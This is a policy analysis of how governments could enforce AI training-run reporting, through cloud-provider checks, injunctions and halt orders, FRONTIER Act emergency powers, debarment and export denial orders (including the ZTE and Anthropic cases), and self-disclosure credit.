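Cloud companies object that customer checks would be costly and invade privacy. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS didn't know whether 25 companies or 1,837 would have to comply. Most of the high estimate came from checking ordinary accounts and updating programs for verifying customers' identities. Requiring checks only at 5.6 million chip-hours or more, about $17 million of computing, would avoid nearly all of that cost.

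Some companies that commented on an earlier notice worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law. Those laws mainly protect individuals, and few individuals rent $17 million of computing. Commercial secrecy is a more serious problem. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to developers that compete with them, and they would like to know how much computation a rival uses across all its providers.

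The regulator could give each developer a filing number when it reports a run or declares that it has none to report. The developer would show the number to its cloud provider, and the provider would include it in its own report. The provider would learn that the developer had filed, but not what the filing contained, and could refuse to supply chips to a large customer that had no number.

Commenters also warned that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud providers and that sophisticated criminals would get around identity checks. Both will happen to some extent, but a developer that needs 17,400 advanced chips for 100 days has far fewer providers to choose from than a criminal who needs one server for a few hours.

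## Injunctions and orders to halt a training run

Suppose a cloud provider's report exposes the example firm's hidden run on day 50 of 100. A fine could take years to collect, and it wouldn't give officials any information about the model while the firm is still training it. A court can act sooner by ordering the firm to file its report or halt the run.

### Filing, pausing and halting

A filing order requires the firm to submit the missing report. A pause order stops the training until the firm files. A halt order stops the training because the model is dangerous, so filing the report doesn't lift the order.

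Halting the run could cost the firm up to $40 million a day. The firm would keep paying the run's daily cost of $20 million while the chips sit idle, and each day's delay to the release could cost another $20 million in profit. The firm can reduce the loss by using the chips to serve customers.

| Order | What the government has to show | What ends it | Cost to the firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
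| File | The firm owed a report and didn't file it | Filing | Perhaps $100,000 |
| Pause | The same, and that a filing order won't be enough | Filing | Up to $40 million a day, until the firm files |
| Halt | The model is dangerous, and the law allows a halt | Removing the danger | Up to $40 million a day, perhaps for months |

A halt needs much better evidence than a filing order because a mistaken halt costs much more. A ten-day halt would cost up to $400 million. In the earlier example, a run's expected harm is $100 million, so a $400 million halt would cost four times what it saved even if it removed all the risk. If the chance of disaster were ten times higher, the expected harm would be $1 billion and the same halt would be worth it. A pause is easier to justify because the firm decides how long it lasts.

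### How judges decide

Courts don't automatically issue an injunction when someone breaks the law. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a permanent injunction must show that they suffered an irreparable injury, that money wouldn't compensate for it, that the balance of hardships favors an injunction, and that an injunction wouldn't harm the public interest.

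A trial over a hidden run would end long after the run itself, so the government would ask for a preliminary injunction. Under *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), it would have to show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the hardships and the public interest favor an order. In *Winter*, environmental groups sued because the Navy was training with sonar off California without a full environmental impact statement. The Supreme Court lifted two restrictions on the exercises because it found that the Navy's need to train outweighed the possible harm to marine mammals.

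Federal agencies have to meet this test too. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Court applied it to the National Labor Relations Board and held that judges should use it unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

*Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982) is probably the closest case to an unreported run. The Navy was dropping bombs into the sea near Vieques, Puerto Rico, without the permit that the Clean Water Act required. The trial judge ordered it to apply for one but let the bombing continue after finding that it wasn't harming the water. The Supreme Court held that the judge could do this. A judge could likewise order the example firm to file its report and let it keep training.

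Judges have less freedom when only a halt can achieve what Congress wanted. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished Tennessee dam, on which the government had spent more than $100 million, to save a small endangered fish. The Endangered Species Act barred federal agencies from destroying such a species' critical habitat, and no paperwork could have made the dam comply. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Navy had violated the Clean Water Act by dropping ordnance into the sea without a permit, but getting a permit could fix that violation. A statutory ban therefore doesn't always require a judge to stop the activity. A firm can likewise fix a missing report by filing it, so a filing order will usually be enough unless the firm disobeys it.

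Four advocacy groups sued five AI companies in November, asking a California judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The groups point to documented cyberattacks and to the companies' own warnings about AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. That forecast doesn't show which training run would cause the harm or how much a halt at five companies would reduce it. The groups would have a better chance of stopping a single model with bad test results.

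### What a pause on day 50 would cost

The government has a strong case for an order requiring the firm to file its report. Officials need the information before the training ends, money can't replace it, and filing is a small burden on the firm. To get an order pausing the training as well, the government would need some reason to expect the firm to disobey, such as deleted logs or ignored letters. A sensible judge might order the firm to file by noon the next day and to stop training only if it misses that deadline, so the firm could comply without losing any training time.

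Stopping a run wouldn't destroy the model. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other values needed to resume training. A checkpoint for a model with 2 trillion weights takes up roughly 30 terabytes, which is little for a large data center. If the example firm saves one every hour, a sudden stop wastes at most an hour of computing, worth about $830,000, and a planned stop wastes almost none. Large runs stop often anyway. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 models, most of them unplanned, according to its 2024 paper.

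A firm that saves a checkpoint before halting a run can still lose its lead over rivals and its place in the queue for chips. If it has rented chips until day 100 and another customer has them from day 101, a 20-day pause starting after day 50 leaves only 30 of the 50 days it still needs.

An injunction may also arrive too late. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days and the judge can usually extend it only once. A preliminary injunction takes longer. If the government sued on day 55 of a 100-day run and the judge ruled on day 80, a pause could affect only the last 20 days. If officials first spent 47 days trying to get documents they needed, as California did with OpenAI, it would already be day 97.

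After training ends, a judge can still order the firm to file its report, provided the duty to report didn't end with the run. The judge could also bar the firm from using or releasing the model until the firm files. That order would be useful because a finished model does little harm while it stays in a locked system.

A firm that ignores an injunction can be held in contempt. To make obeying worthwhile, the judge would have to set the daily fine above the $40 million that the firm saves by continuing. Officials could check compliance within minutes from the site's power readings, but they would need the job logs to show that the firm hadn't moved the run elsewhere.

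### The FRONTIER Act's ban on unregistered development

The registration rule in section 4(k) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill comes close to a pause order. An unregistered large developer found training a frontier model on day 50 would be breaking the law simply by training, regardless of the $10,000 daily penalty. Section 4(j) lets the Attorney General, and state attorneys general who have opted in, seek "an injunction ensuring compliance."

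The pause would probably be short. The disclosure statement doesn't cover training runs, so the developer could file it the same day and resume the run without reporting its size. A firm that had already registered wouldn't have to pause.

Read literally, the ban also covers some trivial mistakes, so an unpaid registration fee or an outdated contact person could make a $2 billion run unlawful. Under *Romero-Barcelo*, a judge can order the developer to fix its paperwork without stopping 278,000 chips.

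A partly trained model may fall outside the ban, because a model isn't a frontier model until its training passes 10^26 operations. The bill also requires that somebody has made the model available or used it in commerce. With 278,000 chips, the example firm passes 10^26 operations on about day 11, but a developer with 29,000 chips doesn't pass it until day 100. On day 50, the smaller developer's lawyers could argue that no frontier model exists yet. The government would answer that this reading gives the word "develop" almost no effect. Congress could settle the question by covering any model that a developer is training, or plans to train, past the threshold.

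### Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk

Section 8 of the bill is the only part designed to halt a dangerous model. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use without going to court first.

| Stage | What the Secretary needs | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provisional order | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days |
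| Final order | A written finding with its factual basis, made while the provisional order is in effect | 90 days |
| Renewal | A new finding based on current facts | Up to 90 days each time |

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. The Secretary can skip this if the risk is too urgent, but must explain why in writing. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lapses seven days after the decision if it hasn't already expired.

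A 45-day provisional order followed by one final order would halt the example firm's training run for 135 days. At $20 million a day, the idle chips alone would cost $2.7 billion, more than the whole run, unless the firm found another use for them.

A missing report alone wouldn't justify an emergency order. To issue one, the Secretary must find a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to an incident as large as those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, such as one with more than 50 deaths. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Hiding a run leaves officials unsure how dangerous the model is, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous. It would matter more alongside other evidence, such as leaked test results showing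 that the model could help design a pathogen.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," so the risk must be present or close, but the disaster itself arguably doesn't have to be. On that reading, the Secretary could halt a model that has a material chance of causing mass deaths next year. A developer would argue that this ignores the ordinary meaning of "imminent." The wording supports the Secretary's position, but a court might hesitate to approve so broad a power.

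Section 8 could also hinder a pause order. Federal officials may limit a model's development only through section 8 if they act "in whole or in substantial part" because the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. To get an injunction under section 4, the Attorney General has to persuade a judge that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and the model's danger is an obvious argument. But the more the government relies on that danger, the more easily the firm can argue that the government should have used section 8. Government lawyers would do better to argue that officials are losing information they can't recover later. Congress could fix the problem by stating that section 8 doesn't limit injunctions against unreported runs.

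Some violations are more serious than a missing form but fall short of an imminent catastrophe. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models. Under such rules, a developer that trained or tested a model in an insecure environment could be violating a specific safety requirement, which would give a judge a better reason to halt the work than late paperwork would.

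### What happens to a firm that ignores an emergency order

The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knows about it and helps to break it, which could include a cloud provider that keeps the chips running. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained in substantial part on the model's output. This keeps the developer from evading the order by fine-tuning the model or copying its abilities into another one.

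The civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day may not be enough to deter the example firm, which could save $40 million a day by carrying on. Other parts of section 8 are more likely to deter it. If the government shows that a firm has broken an order or is about to, the court must order the firm to comply, and the government doesn't have to prove irreparable harm. A firm that disobeys the court is in contempt. A willful violation of the Secretary's order is also a crime, with up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

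A rival bill has a higher fine but would probably do less to halt training runs. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order steps such as cutting off users or shutting a system down after a serious incident, such as a loss of control outside structured testing. Defying an order could bring a fine of $20 million a day. But the bill covers companies that offer AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them, so it may not apply to a model still in training.

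### Standstills, recalls and deletion

Merger law requires companies to report a deal and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. If they don't file properly, the court must extend the waiting period until they do. In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because two of them had taken control of the third's operations before the waiting period ended.

A similar rule for AI could prohibit a covered run from starting until 30 days after the developer reports it. A developer that plans its runs months ahead would lose little, but one that had to leave its chips idle for that time would lose $600 million. The case for waiting is also weaker than in merger law, because two companies are hard to separate after they have combined their staff and factories, whereas a developer can store a finished model without using or releasing it. A waiting period before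 release or internal use would preserve much of the benefit at a lower cost. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill takes roughly this approach, since it would make compliance a condition of deployment, according to Biometric Update.

The European Union's powers are also suited mainly to models already on the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to comply with certain duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make the provider's promises binding. A recall can't retrieve weights that others have downloaded, and Article 93 contains no explicit power to stop a training run.

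The duties listed in Article 93 don't include notifying the Commission that a model has passed the computing threshold. If the Commission learns of an unreported model that poses systemic risk, it can instead designate the model on its own initiative, and the stricter rules then apply without the provider's cooperation.

The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further and made companies delete models. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models and algorithms developed from users' photos without proper consent. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data illegally collected from children. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the agency could have forced them to delete the models if they had contested it.

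Deleting a model makes sense when the unlawful act produced it. Everalbum couldn't have trained the same models without the photos, and keeping the models would have let it profit from using the photos unlawfully. But the example firm's data and chips are lawful, and it would have built the same model if it had filed the report. Deleting a model worth $10 billion in profit would take away 50 times what the firm gained by hiding the run, and could also destroy evidence.

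The argument for deletion is much stronger if the firm keeps training after a judge orders it to stop. The judge could make it delete every checkpoint saved after the order and go back to the day 50 version, so that it loses exactly what it gained by disobeying. Investigators should keep a sealed copy until any appeal is over, because nobody can restore a deleted model if the order turns out to be wrong. They would also have to look for hidden copies.

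### Objections to stopping a run

Stopping a $2 billion project over a missing report would usually be disproportionate if the developer made an honest mistake. But if the developer can end the pause by filing and refuses, it is choosing to lose $40 million a day. A developer that sincerely believes the law doesn't apply could file under protest, and the court could keep the report sealed until it decides. Disproportionality is a stronger objection to a halt order, so officials should need evidence about the model itself to justify one.

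Rivals could also learn that a run exists when it is stopped. Staff talk, a large cluster's power use drops visibly, and a public lawsuit might reveal the model's size. Judges can seal filings, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary must publish final orders, with trade secrets redacted, but need not publish provisional ones. But four congressional committees would receive every order within three days. A firm would reasonably worry about a leak, though it could have avoided most of this risk by filing a confidential report on time.

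Political misuse is harder to prevent. The Secretary works for the president, and an administration could halt one company's run while ignoring a friendlier company's equally dangerous one. The bill requires written reasons for a final order and lets the developer challenge that order in the federal trial court in Washington. It also bars the president from using another law to halt a model on the same grounds. But the Secretary, or an official the Secretary picks, conducts the first hearing, and until a final order replaces a provisional one, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, the example firm could lose $900 million in idle chips without a judge examining the evidence. Congress could let a court review a provisional order within 10 days while the order stays in effect.

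Developers may also argue that an order violates their freedom of speech. Courts have treated computer code as speech for some purposes, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Running chips in a private data center resembles speech even less than posting a program does. A ban on releasing a model's weights would raise a more serious free-speech question, since it would block publication in advance.

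A filing order raises a different problem because it compels the firm to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. A regulator that asked a developer for its views on AI's dangers to society might face the same objection, but a request for the number of operations, the dates of the run and the location of the chips would be much less vulnerable to it.

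## Debarment and loss of export privileges

Besides suing a firm that hides a training run, a government can stop buying from it or cut it off from American exports. Either step could cost the firm far more than a fine would, or almost nothing, depending on who its customers are and where it keeps its chips.

### How exclusion differs from a fine

Debarment excludes a firm from new government contracts for a set period, generally no more than three years. Suspension excludes a firm temporarily while officials investigate, and it normally ends after 12 months, or 18 at most, unless legal proceedings have begun. BIS can also issue an export denial order, which bars a company from deals involving goods, software or technology subject to American export rules.

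Subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation lets agencies debar a firm to protect the government but "not for purposes of punishment." Officials must ask whether the contractor is presently responsible, meaning honest and competent enough to trust with a contract now. The example firm might hide a run in 2027 and, once caught, fire the executives involved and file the missing reports. By 2029 it could argue that the government no longer needed protection from it, although it would still owe any fine. Debarment is therefore less of a deterrent to a firm that expects to reform after being caught.

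### Procedure and grounds

An agency first sends the firm a notice of proposed debarment, which by itself stops new awards across the government. The firm has 30 days to respond and can usually get a hearing if it disputes important facts. Without a conviction or civil judgment, the agency must show that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. A suspension requires only "adequate evidence" and can begin before the firm has responded.

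The grounds for debarment include making false statements and falsifying or destroying records, which could cover a developer that reported a false operation count and then altered its logs. Failing to file isn't a listed ground, so the agency would have to use the catch-all ground for any cause serious enough to affect the firm's present responsibility. That might cover a firm that deliberately hid a $2 billion run, but it would be hard to apply to an honest miscount.

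Even when grounds for exclusion exist, officials don't have to exclude the contractor. They can instead sign an administrative agreement that restricts the contractor's conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*.

Debarment also has gaps. Existing contracts usually continue, and an agency head can approve a new one for a compelling reason. Other contractors may generally still buy a debarred firm's ordinary commercial products, so a debarred developer might still sell to agencies through a cloud company. The procurement rules also don't cover grants or "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible deals often used for new technology, according to the Federal Register (2025). The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was an "other transaction" agreement. An agency could still refuse to sign such a deal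 with a debarred firm, but the debarment rules wouldn't require it to.

### What a denial order stops

A denial order binds other companies as well as the one it names. According to Steptoe, the order against the Chinese equipment maker ZTE barred it from any transaction involving items exported from the United States under the export rules, and restricted anyone else from helping it obtain them. American producers couldn't even sell ZTE common electronic parts or commercial software (*Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE*).

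An American developer would lose less. It could still buy chips for a data center in Texas, because a sale inside the country isn't normally an export. BIS has also generally treated the remote use of software on American servers as a service rather than an export, so foreign customers could probably keep using the developer's models online. The order would hurt a developer with data centers abroad much more, since suppliers couldn't ship American chips to those data centers or repair the chips already there.

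### ZTE's 89 days

ZTE's 2017 settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea included a seven-year denial order, which BIS suspended on condition that the company complied with the agreement. The settlement also required an independent monitor and compliance audits, according to Orrick's *ZTE Trade Controls Denial Order* (2018).

ZTE had told BIS that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the illegal sales. It had dismissed four senior employees, but in early 2018 it admitted that it had paid the other 35 their full bonuses. On April 15, BIS activated the denial order, which was to last until March 13, 2025 (Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018)). The immediate cause was a false report to a regulator, which makes the case unusually relevant to training-run reporting laws.

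American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, according to JD Supra. On May 9, ZTE told investors that its main operations had stopped. Four days later, President Trump wrote that he was working with China's president to get the company back into business, adding, "Too many jobs in China lost." He later mentioned ZTE's American suppliers and the wider trade talks.

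In June, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, place $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept a compliance team chosen by BIS for ten years. BIS lifted the ban on July 13, after 89 days. If ZTE breaks the terms during those ten years, the new order, available on govinfo, allows BIS to collect the $400 million "in full or in part" and activate a new ten-year denial order. Some members of Congress wanted to restore the ban, according to *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018), but they failed.

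A sanction can be too severe to keep in place. The denial order against ZTE would have destroyed a company with tens of thousands of employees, and two presidents ended up negotiating over it. A company that expects such a negotiation has less reason to fear the order. But the government did get ZTE to replace its whole board, which it probably couldn't have done without first shutting the company down.

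A sanction's deterrent effect depends on how likely the government is to keep it in place. Suppose a lasting cutoff would cost the example firm $20 billion, but the firm sees only a 2% chance that the government would maintain it. If a cutoff that is later lifted would cost the firm nothing, the expected cost of being caught is $400 million. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $100 million, half of what the firm gains by hiding the run. An $800 million fine that the government reliably collects would deter the firm better.

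### What each sanction would cost

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That averages at most $100 million a year, and Anthropic took in that much in revenue about every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026. Cloud companies sell much more to the government. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share one Pentagon cloud contract with a ceiling of $9 billion, and they also sell to civilian agencies.

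There are no good public estimates of what a denial order would cost an American developer, so the table relies on assumptions. The example firm makes $100 million a year in sales to the government and earns 40% of its $60 billion in revenue abroad. A hypothetical cloud company makes $5 billion a year in sales to the government. The last assumption is that half of any lost sales would have been profit.

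| Sanction | Sales lost | Profit lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example firm, debarred for three years | $300 million | $150 million |
| The same, if private customers also leave | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Cloud company, debarred for three years | $15 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Example firm, 89-day denial order that stops a tenth of foreign sales | $590 million | $290 million |
| Example firm, 89-day denial order that stops all foreign sales | $5.9 billion | $2.9 billion |

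Debarment alone would cost the example firm far less than the $800 million needed to deter it, and the true loss could be even smaller because existing contracts usually continue. The same debarment would cost the cloud company more than nine times that amount. A rule that debarred every violator for three years would barely affect a laboratory with few public contracts but might cost a cloud company billions for a similar offense.

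The second row is the most uncertain. Anthropic estimated that the restrictions the government announced in 2026 would cut its revenue that year by "multiple billions of dollars." But that was the company's own figure in a lawsuit, and the restrictions went well beyond debarment.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The dispute behind that estimate was about terms of use, not a failure to report. Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. In February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused.

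On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The government had apparently never used one of those laws against an American company before, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026).

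Because the two laws send challenges to different courts, Anthropic brought two cases. They have so far ended in opposite results.

| | Federal trial court in San Francisco, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
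| When the company had to be heard | Before the exclusion | Afterward was enough |
| Reason for the exclusion | Largely its public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) leaves the designation under the 2018 law in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request.

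The cases are useful evidence on due process because a hearing might have changed the government's view of the facts. The Pentagon warned in a four-page risk memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company couldn't access or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and wrote that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding beforehand. But the appeals court thought the company could still limit what Claude would do, because the military would need new versions and Anthropic shapes each one through training, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court also held that any lack of early notice was harmless, because Anthropic later received the government's evidence, responded and lost.

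In assessing political motive, Judge Lin relied partly on the officials' own words. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company," and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance." The memo attributed the higher risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The appeals court agreed that the law protects the company's advocacy on AI safety, but found that this advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion.

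Thayer (2026), who had supported the government in court, reasonably argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. But even if the Pentagon was right to drop Anthropic, it could have done so less drastically. Lawfare argued that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor. In the appeals court, Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that a replacement supplier would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

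The dispute could also discourage truthful reporting. Suppose the example firm sees a 5% chance that officials who dislike it will use a truthful report as an excuse to exclude it, costing it $1.5 billion in profit. Hiding the run is then worth another $75 million to the firm, and the fine needed to deter it rises from $800 million to $1.1 billion. A reporting law that allows exclusion should therefore require proof of a specific violation and a hearing before officials exclude a firm, except in real emergencies.

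### When the government needs the supplier

A government that relies on a few developers may not be able to carry out a threat to exclude one. If replacing a supplier would cost agencies $1 billion, and excluding it would bring $300 million worth of better compliance from others, the supplier can guess that the government will settle. The threat is even weaker if several developers break the same rule, since officials can't exclude them all.

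The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows some of this tension. Hegseth threatened both to declare the company a risk and to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. After the designation, the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By April, other parts of the government were discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model. Still, the Pentagon did designate the company a risk, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that there were many other vendors to choose from. A threat to exclude a supplier is more credible when agencies can switch quickly, so contracts that let them move their work between models would help with enforcement as well as price.

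Earlier cases also suggest that the government can exclude large suppliers, at least for a while. The Air Force suspended three Boeing space units in 2003 after employees obtained a competitor's documents. It granted exceptions for some launches and lifted the suspension after 20 months. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP, a major supplier of military fuel, in 2012 after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP kept its existing contracts and regained access to new ones in 2014 under an agreement that included an independent auditor.

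### Sanctions the government could keep in place

The simplest remedy for agencies' dependence on a company is to debar only part of it. Agencies can already limit a debarment to particular divisions or products. If the cloud company's AI unit accounted for a tenth of its federal sales, debarring only that unit for three years would cost the company $750 million in profit, close to the $800 million needed to deter the example firm. Agencies could keep using the company's email and storage services.

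Debarment is harder to negotiate away under water pollution law. After certain criminal convictions, the facility where the violation happened automatically becomes ineligible for federal contracts until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies that the company has fixed the problem. Congress could similarly bar agencies from buying any model whose training run the developer hadn't reported. Agencies could keep using older models, and the developer could end the ban by filing. The ban would do little to deter the example firm, which sells the government only $100 million a year, and it would not deter the firm from leaving a model unreported if it used that model only internally.

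Suspended orders have a mixed record. ZTE's first one didn't stop it from misleading BIS, and Seagate's was a condition of its settlement, so neither case shows that the threat alone works. ZTE's second order was better designed because it also let BIS collect $400 million without closing the company, which is a more believable threat than shutting down a major employer.

An appointed monitor could make a suspended penalty a stronger deterrent. Suppose the example firm settles its first case with a suspended penalty of $400 million, and a monitor with access to its job logs raises the chance of detecting another hidden run from 25% to 80%. The expected penalty for a second run rises from $100 million to $320 million, which is more than the $200 million gain. The regulator should choose the monitor, as BIS did in ZTE's second settlement, because auditors who depend on their clients tend to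 be lenient. The firm would have to let an outsider see its most valuable secrets, but unlike a debarred firm, it could keep supplying the government.

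## Credit for firms that report their own violations

Many agencies impose smaller penalties on firms that report their own violations promptly and fully than on firms that officials catch. This policy suits training-run reporting well because officials may never find a hidden run themselves, and a firm that reports its violation during the run gives them information they can still use.

### The price of a confession

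The standard theory comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, a party that breaks a rule can confess and pay a certain sum, r. It can also stay silent and face a probability, p, of an examination that leads to a penalty, s. A party that cares only about the average sum of money confesses if

r ≤ p × s

With an $800 million penalty and a 25% chance of detection, staying silent costs the example firm $200 million on average. The firm will therefore report its violation only if doing so costs $200 million or less, which requires a discount of at least 75%. A 50% discount would fail because the firm would swap an average loss of $200 million for a certain loss of $400 million.

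| Detection probability | Average cost of silence | Smallest discount that works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $80 million | 90% |
| 25% | $200 million | 75% |
| 50% | $400 million | 50% |
| 80% | $640 million | 20% |

The discount can also be too large. If confessing cost only $100 million, the firm could hide the run, collect its $200 million gain, confess, and keep the remaining $100 million. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that r should equal p × s, which leaves the incentive to obey the rule unchanged. The government still benefits, because it doesn't have to look for violators that have confessed.

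A risk-averse firm will pay more than its expected loss to avoid a risk. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a firm worth $1 billion would pay up to about $331 million to avoid a 25% chance of losing $800 million, so a 59% discount on that penalty would be enough to persuade it to report. A firm worth $300 billion would pay barely more than the expected loss of $200 million.

In practice, a firm can't be sure it will get the discount. Suppose the example firm thinks there is a 20% chance that officials will reject its claim for credit and impose the full $800 million. Confessing would then cost $320 million on average, so the firm stays silent. A confession may also bring hearings and lost customers. If those cost $50 million, the reduced fine has to fall to $150 million to offset them. This doesn't weaken deterrence, because the firm still loses $200 million in all.

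### BIS's terms

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) sets out the terms for exporters that report their own violations. The agency's penalty guidelines, as reproduced by CustomsMobile in August 2026, define a voluntary self-disclosure as a "self-initiated notification" of an apparent violation. The company's senior management must authorize the disclosure, and the government must receive it before it has learned substantially the same information from another source and opened an inquiry.

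For a significant violation, the company should notify BIS as soon as possible after discovering it. The company then has 180 days to send a full account with supporting documents and a signed certification that the account is true. BIS recommends a review of the previous five years, and gives no credit for violations the company leaves out. BIS can extend the deadline, but may ask the company to pause the time limit for suing in return. Missing the deadline isn't a further violation, but it can reduce or eliminate the credit.

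Companies can report minor errors in a short form and combine a quarter's worth in one submission. BIS generally resolves these reports within 60 days by taking no action or sending a warning letter.

BIS halves the maximum base penalty for companies that disclose violations. Since 2024, it has also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason to increase the penalty. This increase can make even a modest discount enough to persuade firms to report. If the example firm faced a $400 million penalty for reporting and $1.2 billion if caught deliberately staying silent, it would report at any detection probability above one in three.

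These terms recently applied to the German manufacturer Bosch, which sold Huawei about $72.4 million of sensors and software without the necessary licenses between September 2020 and September 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). Bosch disclosed the sales itself and paid a penalty of half their value.

Whether Bosch would have saved money by staying silent depends on how BIS would have classified the case. For an ordinary violation that a company doesn't disclose, the base penalty can reach the full $72.4 million, so disclosing and paying $36 million makes sense only if the chance of being caught is at least 50%. For an egregious violation, the base penalty can reach about $145 million, so a 25% chance is enough. Bosch had some reason to fear discovery, because outside companies had already raised the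 rule with it and one had mentioned Seagate's $300 million penalty (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has usually been lenient toward companies that disclose possible violations. Of the disclosures it received and resolved in fiscal 2005, 55% ended with a finding of no violation and 42% with a warning letter, according to its *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. But leniency isn't guaranteed. The engineering company Exyte disclosed about $2.8 million of transactions and still received a $1.5 million penalty, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

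BIS credits its policy changes since 2022 with a nearly 30% rise in significant disclosures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Encourage Self-Disclosures*. The figure has no comparison group, so companies may have disclosed more because they broke more rules. BIS's then enforcement chief said in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations* that the fast track for minor violations sped up cases but didn't change the number of disclosures.

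### When the Justice Department declines to prosecute

On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice announced its first policy on self-disclosure for all corporate crimes except antitrust offenses. Under the policy, the department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully, fixes the problem promptly and has no aggravating circumstances, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

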